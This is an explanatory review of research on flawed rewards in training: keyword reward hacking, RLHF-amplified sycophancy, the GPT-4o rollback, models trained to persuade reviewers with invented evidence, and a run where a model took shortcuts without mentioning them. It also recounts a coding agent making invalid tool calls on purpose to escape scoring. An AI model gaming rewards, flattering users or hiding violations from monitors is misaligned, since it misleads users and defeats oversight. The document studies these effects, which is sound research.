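Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage, and the extent depended on the behavior that came with the trigger. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with the word and usually still did the arithmetic, but they stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program, made up its output, and lost the ability to do the sums.

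Before training, the models could reliably write a keyword but solved only about a fifth of the problems. Doing the arithmetic therefore earned an average reward of about 0.2 at first, while using the keyword earned 1 every time. So training can favor a fault even when the checker approves every correct answer. The example with three kinds of output doesn't capture this.

Egashira and colleagues tested about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. They measured how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, which were worse than average. When the checker accepted every answer containing it, the model ended up repeating its instructions, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% of answers, which were about equally bad. That model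 stopped using the phrase before it could do harm and reached 89% accuracy.

A checker's initial false acceptance rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, the researchers made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. This reduced initial false acceptances but led to worse results, apparently because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

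Two other results are more encouraging. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the fault and learned almost normally. Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct answers.

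The planted faults were blatant and arithmetic is an unusually clean task, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with faults nobody planted. One AI judge tended to approve answers that began with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, incomplete unit tests for a set of Python problems gave a model undeserved rewards without affecting its accuracy on new problems, and the number of undeserved rewards didn't grow over 800 training steps. The model apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that passed the tests. The reviewers conclude that a fault's danger depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to trigger it.

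### From automatic checkers to people

The arithmetic of J applies to any source of approvals and rejections, human or not. The experiments carry over less directly because their checkers made errors at fixed rates or by fixed rules, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has extended the theory of random errors to errors a model can exploit.

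Human verdicts usually reach the trained system through a reward model. A reward model fitted to many verdicts learns roughly what share of people would approve each kind of output, so one reviewer's slip has little influence. The gap in approval rates between correct and violating outputs is still J, but with enough verdicts most of the random scatter around it disappears. Halving J roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed to detect the gap with the same confidence.

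Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove reviewers' systematic errors. If people approve 98% of plausible errors, a larger sample only helps the reward model learn that approval rate more precisely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the similar point that averaging over more people may not cancel out inconsistencies that depend on a prompt's framing and topic.

Both kinds of error are common in human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, gradual changes in standards, and a tendency to find longer answers more helpful as influences on annotators' judgments. A tired reviewer who makes more mistakes on every kind of output adds mainly random error, since the model can't control who reviews its work or when. A preference for long answers adds systematic error, because the model controls how much it writes.

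Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* provides the clearest evidence that models learn such patterns from people. It describes a reward model that learned to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, even though users weren't rewarding the goodbye itself. Meta then trained a chatbot partly on these predictions. At the highest weight the researchers gave them, hearts increased by 28%, but the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

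The result shows that a moderate statistical tendency in human reactions is enough to change a model's behavior, even with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a third of the weight on hearts, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, though "bye" still became more common. The result doesn't measure how badly a careful reviewer's errors would mislead a model, because a heart isn't a judgment of correctness and users gave one to only about one message in 1,000.

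Training on human verdicts can also work much as intended. Cursor reports that training its code-completion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Given the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted would rise by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

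People may be harder to exploit than a fixed rule. Different reviewers have different weaknesses, so a trick that works on only some of them resembles Egashira and colleagues' keyword, which worked only half the time. People can also become suspicious when every answer starts with "Certainly". In its account of training a coding agent called Composer on users' responses, Cursor argues that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That is a good argument for failures that users notice, but it doesn't cover security holes they never discover or gaps elsewhere in the process. For example, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make such calls on purpose, which kept those attempts from being scored.

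People also may not mean an approval as a reward of 1. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained virtual animals. Their feedback fit the pattern of comments on particular actions better than that of rewards for the learner to maximize. A reviewer might similarly approve a flawed draft to mean "this is going in the right direction", and a training procedure would give it the same reward as a finished one.

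Before training, developers can check for the dangerous case, in which reviewers approve some kind of violation more often than correct work. They can plant several kinds of violation and compare the approval rate of each with that of correct work. A single J for all violations would hide the dangerous kind. The comparison would miss any kind that nobody thought to include, and a model that generates millions of outputs during training has many chances to produce one.

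## When reviewers prefer agreement

When a reviewer compares two answers, a preference for one kind of answer can bias the result, while general leniency raises both scores equally and cancels out. The best-studied preference of this kind is for answers that agree with the user.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from scores, but developers see only the choices and have to work backward. If people pick A over B with probability *p*, then

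score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is the *log-odds* of the choice. A 62% preference gives a difference of about 0.5, 73% gives 1, and 99% gives 4.6.

With many answers, training adjusts the scores to best predict all the choices together. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the model scores A two points above C and predicts people will pick A over C 88% of the time. Real choices don't always follow this pattern, and when they don't, no set of scores fits them exactly.

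Suppose a reviewer mentally adds half a point to every answer that agrees with the user. An agreeing answer that would otherwise have beaten a correction half the time now wins 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score agreement half a point higher.

### How training amplifies agreement

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a narrow form of it, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. The model can agree or correct the user, and the paper examines which response training makes more common.

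With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which keeps it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, training tries to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the strength of the optimization, since a higher β reduces the penalty for moving away from the old model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

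Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief half the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, and agreement rises from 50% to 73%. Agreeing every time would raise the average reward by 0.25 instead of 0.12, but the penalty would be 0.35 instead of 0.06, so training stops at 73%.

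A reward model would learn a gap of 0.5 from people who pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At β = 5, training on this mild preference would produce a model that agrees 92% of the time. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 2 would raise this to 2.7%.

Real answers of the same kind earn different rewards. In this general case, Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization makes a behavior more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, the behavior is positively correlated with e^(β × reward). When optimization is weak, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

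They then trace that difference to the people who compared the answers. For every possible pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they calculate the log-odds that people pick the agreeing one, then average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, this average equals the difference in average reward, so its sign determines whether weak optimization increases or reduces agreement.

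The average log-odds can favor correction even when people pick agreement more often, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest win only 1% of the time. People then pick agreement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds is (0.9 × 0.41) − (0.1 × 4.60), or about −0.09, which favors correction.

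This offers little protection in practice, because the average determines the direction only when optimization is weak. In this example, agreement becomes more common once β exceeds about 0.1. Training removes the terrible agreeing answers and keeps those that people mildly prefer, so at β = 2 agreement rises from 50% to 67%. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few corrections earn very high rewards, so strong optimization favors correction even though weak optimization favors agreement.

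### What reward models prefer

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the ideal solution, and it does not establish how often real reward models favor agreement. To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's tentative guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

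Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward models favored correction. If every gap were half a point in either direction, and the original model agreed half the time, training at β = 2 would raise agreement to 73% on, say, 35% of the prompts and lower it to 27% on the rest, so overall agreement would fall from 50% to 43%. A developer who tracked only the overall figure would see an improvement and miss that the model had become worse on about a third of prompts.

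The researchers also tested whether the gaps predict the effects of optimization. They used *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A different language model had written the answers used to sort the prompts, so the sorting didn't guarantee this result. They also found that a Llama-based model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. However, one pair of models is weak evidence about training in general.

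The 30–40% figure may partly reflect tone. The model wrote the agreeing answers under an instruction to support the user's stance, which may have made them more encouraging, and reward models may score encouraging answers higher regardless of accuracy. Some prompts, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, also contained no clear false belief.

### What people prefer

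In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices collected by Anthropic, for 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used those features to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful answers.

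The same researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored agreement, because the agreeing answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the correction came with no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

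Crowd workers who saw the agreeing answers and the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging answers to someone else's question and couldn't look anything up, so some of them may not have known which answer was true. Optimizing answers with the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

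Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader assess both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They studied three datasets:

- **HH-RLHF**, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request.
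- **Chatbot Arena**, a public platform where users vote between answers from different models.
- **Community Alignment**, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers split these choices into pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
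| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36, not far below the 0.5 in the example.

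Much of this preference is probably harmless. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the grader flagged preferred answers for unwarranted agreement only about two percentage points more often than the alternatives, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference. Preferred answers were also less likely to dispute a valid claim, by four points in Chatbot Arena. Some people who seem to reward flattery may instead be rejecting undeserved criticism.

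Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims is the most worrying figure in the table. A user who has behaved badly in a quarrel may vote for the answer that takes their side. But when users made an invalid claim and seemed open to criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (a gap of −3.5 points).

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy should be stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they are likely to share any mistaken belief in them. The results for moral claims in Chatbot Arena fit this idea, but the overall gaps don't, because HH-RLHF has the largest gap even though its workers were only asked to imagine themselves as the user. The datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so a better test would have prompt writers and other people judge the same pairs of answers.

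### Sycophancy before preference training

People's preferences may not be the main reason that finished models are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of open models with released versions from each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it on preferences. Before preference training, the models scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after it.

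Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. These mixed results fit the theory, which predicts a rise only where the reward favors agreement. They are evidence that preference training doesn't cause most sycophancy, but training on other preference data could produce a larger rise.

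One of the families, OLMo 3, became more sycophantic on all three tests during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the same stage of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training it on preferred and rejected answers together. As the paper's title indicates, neutral data can be enough to transfer sycophancy, so a rise during preference training doesn't prove that anyone preferred agreement.

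The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only learned to predict text shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. All the versions from later training stages gave in more often. Giving in to objections therefore comes from those stages, which include fine-tuning on examples as well as preference training.

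### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved feedback from users rather than paid annotators. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

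OpenAI gave its first explanation on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

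A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.4 points above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 0.6 points above correction. With 20% of the weight on the ratings, the combined reward still favors correction by 0.2 points. With 50%, it favors agreement by 0.1, and optimization pushes the model in the opposite direction. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

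OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Its trials measure success partly by thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers, so a preference for agreement could inflate both the reward in training and the results of the trial.

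OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode is reasonable evidence that user feedback can help make a model sycophantic, but it is weak evidence about paid annotation, which works differently.

Paid annotators usually follow instructions when comparing answers, often to questions they didn't ask. ChatGPT users choose when to rate an answer, have no instructions, and may be rating one that has just contradicted them. They may also react to how an answer feels before they learn whether its advice was good.

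Paid annotators can share biases too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful work could change what annotators prefer. If the work affected most of them in the same way, hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the bias. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that developers could apply during training. It subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common is

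λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(β × reward) of agreeing answers / average e^(β × reward) of correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model the least. In the example with a constant reward gap of 0.5, λ is also 0.5, and agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 73%. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a developer who wanted less sycophancy than the original model had would need a larger one.

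OpenAI tried something similar after the rollback. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this training.

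The correction requires a detector that can recognize, during training, both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Agreement can be hard to spot because an answer may mention only the evidence for the user's claim without ever endorsing it. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimization may exploit any systematic mistake the detector makes.

Suppose the detector misses 20% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction by mistake. With the same reward gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 and β = 2, agreement rises from 50% to 57%, and the share of agreeing answers that the detector misses doubles to 40%. At β = 10, the model agrees 97% of the time, and the detector misses almost all of those answers.

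## Whether training for approval makes violations harder to catch

In the last example, the same detector caught 80% of agreeing answers before training and 60% afterward. Human reviewers' catch rates can fall in the same way. A falling catch rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to deceive people, or even that its work has become worse.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

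Suppose a model's outputs contain 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. If reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, they catch 48 + 4 = 52 errors, a catch rate of 52%.

Now suppose training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, so 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones disappear. This leaves 12 obvious errors and 36 subtle ones. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, catch 9.6 + 3.6 = 13.2 of the remaining 48, or about 28%.

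| Rounds of training | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Catch rate | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 52% | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 36 | 28% | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 15% | 30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 29 | 11% | 26 |

With further rounds, the catch rate falls toward 10%, the rate at which reviewers catch subtle errors. But the number of errors they approve also falls, from 48 to 26 after three rounds, so people who rely on the reviewed work are better off. Nothing in the process resembles deception.

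A much worse change can produce the same catch rate. Suppose the task is too hard for the model to become more accurate, so training only replaces the errors that reviewers catch with other errors. If the new errors have the same mix of obvious and subtle as the ones reviewers missed, the model still makes 100 errors, 25 obvious and 75 subtle. Reviewers again catch about 28%, but they now approve about 73 errors instead of 48.

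To tell these cases apart, a developer has to count approved errors as a share of all outputs, which requires knowing which outputs are wrong. The reviewers may also have changed, since people tend to demand more evidence before reporting an error as errors become rarer, so they might catch fewer errors of every kind. A developer could check for this by mixing in errors saved from before training. If reviewers catch fewer of those than they used to, the drop in detection can't be entirely due to the new errors being harder to catch.

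Training can also make the same error more convincing, for example if the model starts supporting a false claim with an invented statistic. Training reinforces whatever earned approval, so this can happen without the model planning to deceive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers explain why a particular kind of error spreads.

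### Persuasive answers and tangled programs

In the best-known experiment on this question, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people it is right without making it right more often. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

They used two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had first learned to imitate human answers or programs.

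The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- **Task-specific (question answering).** A reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier experiment.
- **General (question answering).** A reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming.** A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule stood in for the student reviewers' own simple tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the students' correlation with each other (0.63).

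Reviewers judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Reviewers rated their confidence that each output was correct, and ratings above 50% counted as approval.

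| Reward | Change in approval rate | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it fails can't distort the comparison. The errors can still differ, since the trained model can write a different wrong program or give a different argument for the same wrong answer.

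Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behavior, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward model. The models therefore weren't just getting rid of their obvious errors. The published figures also allow an estimate of how many more errors reviewers approved. The approval rate minus the share of correct outputs equals false acceptances minus false rejections, and the reviewers' error rate equals their sum. So, as shares of all outputs,

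false acceptances = ½ × (approval rate − share correct + reviewers' error rate)

With the general reward model, false acceptances rose by ½ × (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4), or about 9 percentage points. If correctness did not change in the other two settings, false acceptances rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward model and 14 points in programming. This pattern resembles the case in which training replaces errors with subtler ones.

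A more lenient threshold can't fully explain the results either. When half the answers are correct, Youden's index (J) equals one minus twice the reviewers' error rate. On that assumption, J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. Leniency alone can't make J negative, so reviewers in the task-specific setting were probably approving wrong answers more often than right ones. Further training on their verdicts would then have favored wrong answers.

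The additional errors don't seem to come from a few weak reviewers or from less effort. Across settings, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors on the trained model's outputs than on the original's. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers had also dismissed some freelancers who made too many mistakes in a practice round, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, so less carefully chosen reviewers might have done worse.

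The outputs may help explain what went wrong. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original sometimes invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence and sometimes gave arguments for both answers at once. The trained model supported a single answer with more plausible quotations and statistics. One reviewer approved a wrong answer because of figures the model had made up.

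On programming tasks, the trained model wrote fewer lines that would obviously crash on unusual inputs, which students often looked for first. Its incorrect programs also had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a student tried. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the student wrote.

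Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the output was correct. Correctness improved, and false acceptances increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that most of the problem came from flaws in the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is harder to interpret for question answering, because the perfect reward did not depend on the models' arguments. The arguments remained unconvincing, so reviewers often answered "unsure", which counted as not approving.

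None of this establishes that the models internally distinguished their wrong answers from their right ones. The researchers tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but the method used on the new model did little better than chance. Perhaps the model's internal activity didn't differ between its persuasive mistakes and its correct work, but the method may also have measured the wrong signal.

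### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect came from mistakes in the experiment. When they reran the original code for question answering with the general reward model, they got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained models chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released by the original team already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

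The code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as unanswerable. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it answered well over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage.

The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument but none of the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding convincing but had almost no way to tell whether it was true. This is an extreme case of systematic false acceptance. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so training could improve little except the argument's persuasiveness.

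Chandna and colleagues then corrected the general reward setting. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. They no longer saw *reward hacking*, which here means that the reward rises while accuracy falls.

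This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the original model from becoming more accurate, but it is less clear why the reward hacking disappeared. When the researchers removed most of the passage again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. In their summary, they blame only the missing text, but this result suggests that the change of model or instructions also mattered. They did not test those two changes separately.

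Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking too narrowly to settle the question about reviewers. A model that answers at chance can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. In the original experiment, accuracy barely fell, and the main finding was that people approved more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, which is the only way to show whether that still happens after the corrections.

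The gain in accuracy matters even without that test. After the original training, about half of the answers were wrong and reviewers approved about 70% of those, so roughly a third of all answers were approved errors. The corrected model was wrong only 28% of the time, so that share would have been lower even if reviewers had approved every error. If they had approved 70% of the errors, the share would have been about 20%, slightly below the original model's roughly 22% before training. The catch rate could therefore have fallen just as far without leaving users worse off.

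Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward model either, citing a tight budget. Each run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days. The same criticism probably applies to that reward model, because it had learned to judge arguments without seeing the passages.

The critics also did not retrain the programming model, where the argument that there was a mistake is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

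The original team denies that the missing information was a mistake. It says the reward models were flawed by design, because real reviewers also work with limited information and can't check every long document. It adds that judges in an earlier experiment on AI debate didn't have the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the 2024 paper didn't mention the restriction. The original team also argues that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. It maintains that the effect was unintended because nobody told the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so.

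Some real reviewers judge a summary without reading the full report, and training on their approvals could similarly reward invention. But the freelancers in this experiment could consult the passage, so a reward model without it wasn't a realistic imitation of them. A company that gave its annotators a document would normally want its reward model to have it too.

The question-answering results are therefore good evidence about training with a reward that can't detect the truth, but poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. *The Policy Cliff*, which appeared before the re-examination, treats them as compelling evidence of a flaw in RLHF, and that now looks too strong. The programming result has held up better. Its reward was a fixed rule instead of a model trained on human verdicts, but the rule resembled how the students judged programs. The students went on to approve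 more faulty programs.

The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the human study with the corrected question-answering model. Researchers could compare approved errors as a share of all answers before and after training, and the catch rate for questions the model got wrong both times. An increase in the share of approved errors would be bad for users. If only the catch rate fell, the reason could be that the easy errors had gone.

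### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives reviewers another way to catch violations. For example, a programming model might write that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug. A reviewer who reads this can reject the code even if it looks fine.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents Google's safety work on the model.

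Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages measure different things, and the 61% fall is easy to misread. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, a 26% increase would mean 1,260 at the end.

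| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The model must mostly have been using fewer telltale words rather than admitting to far fewer shortcuts. A developer who counted those words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behavior got worse. A reviewer who caught all the mentioned shortcuts and no others would have caught 89% of the total at the start and 64% at the end.

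The total number of shortcuts seems to have risen, so training did more than harmlessly remove the violations that were easy to catch. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward and taking one often raises it, training will favor taking shortcuts silently, even if the model never planned to hide anything.

Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, rather than longer training in general. The evidence is limited to a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. The solution features are only indirect signs of shortcuts, and the figures describe what the model wrote, not how often people missed a violation.

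Other accidents of this kind may do less damage. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some training runs. It saw no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. The damage probably depends on how strongly the reward penalizes statements that reveal violations and how often the model makes them.

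Developers can avoid direct pressure on the reasoning by grading only the final output. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Harmless-looking reasoning may also make a harmless-looking answer more likely, because the model writes its answer after its reasoning. When that answer earns approval, training reinforces the reasoning as well.

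The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and its experiments suggest that the remedies help. Its findings are more relevant to ordinary review than Google's accident is, because most reviewers approve or reject finished work. Even if reviewers never grade the reasoning, their verdicts may gradually make it less reliable for finding violations.
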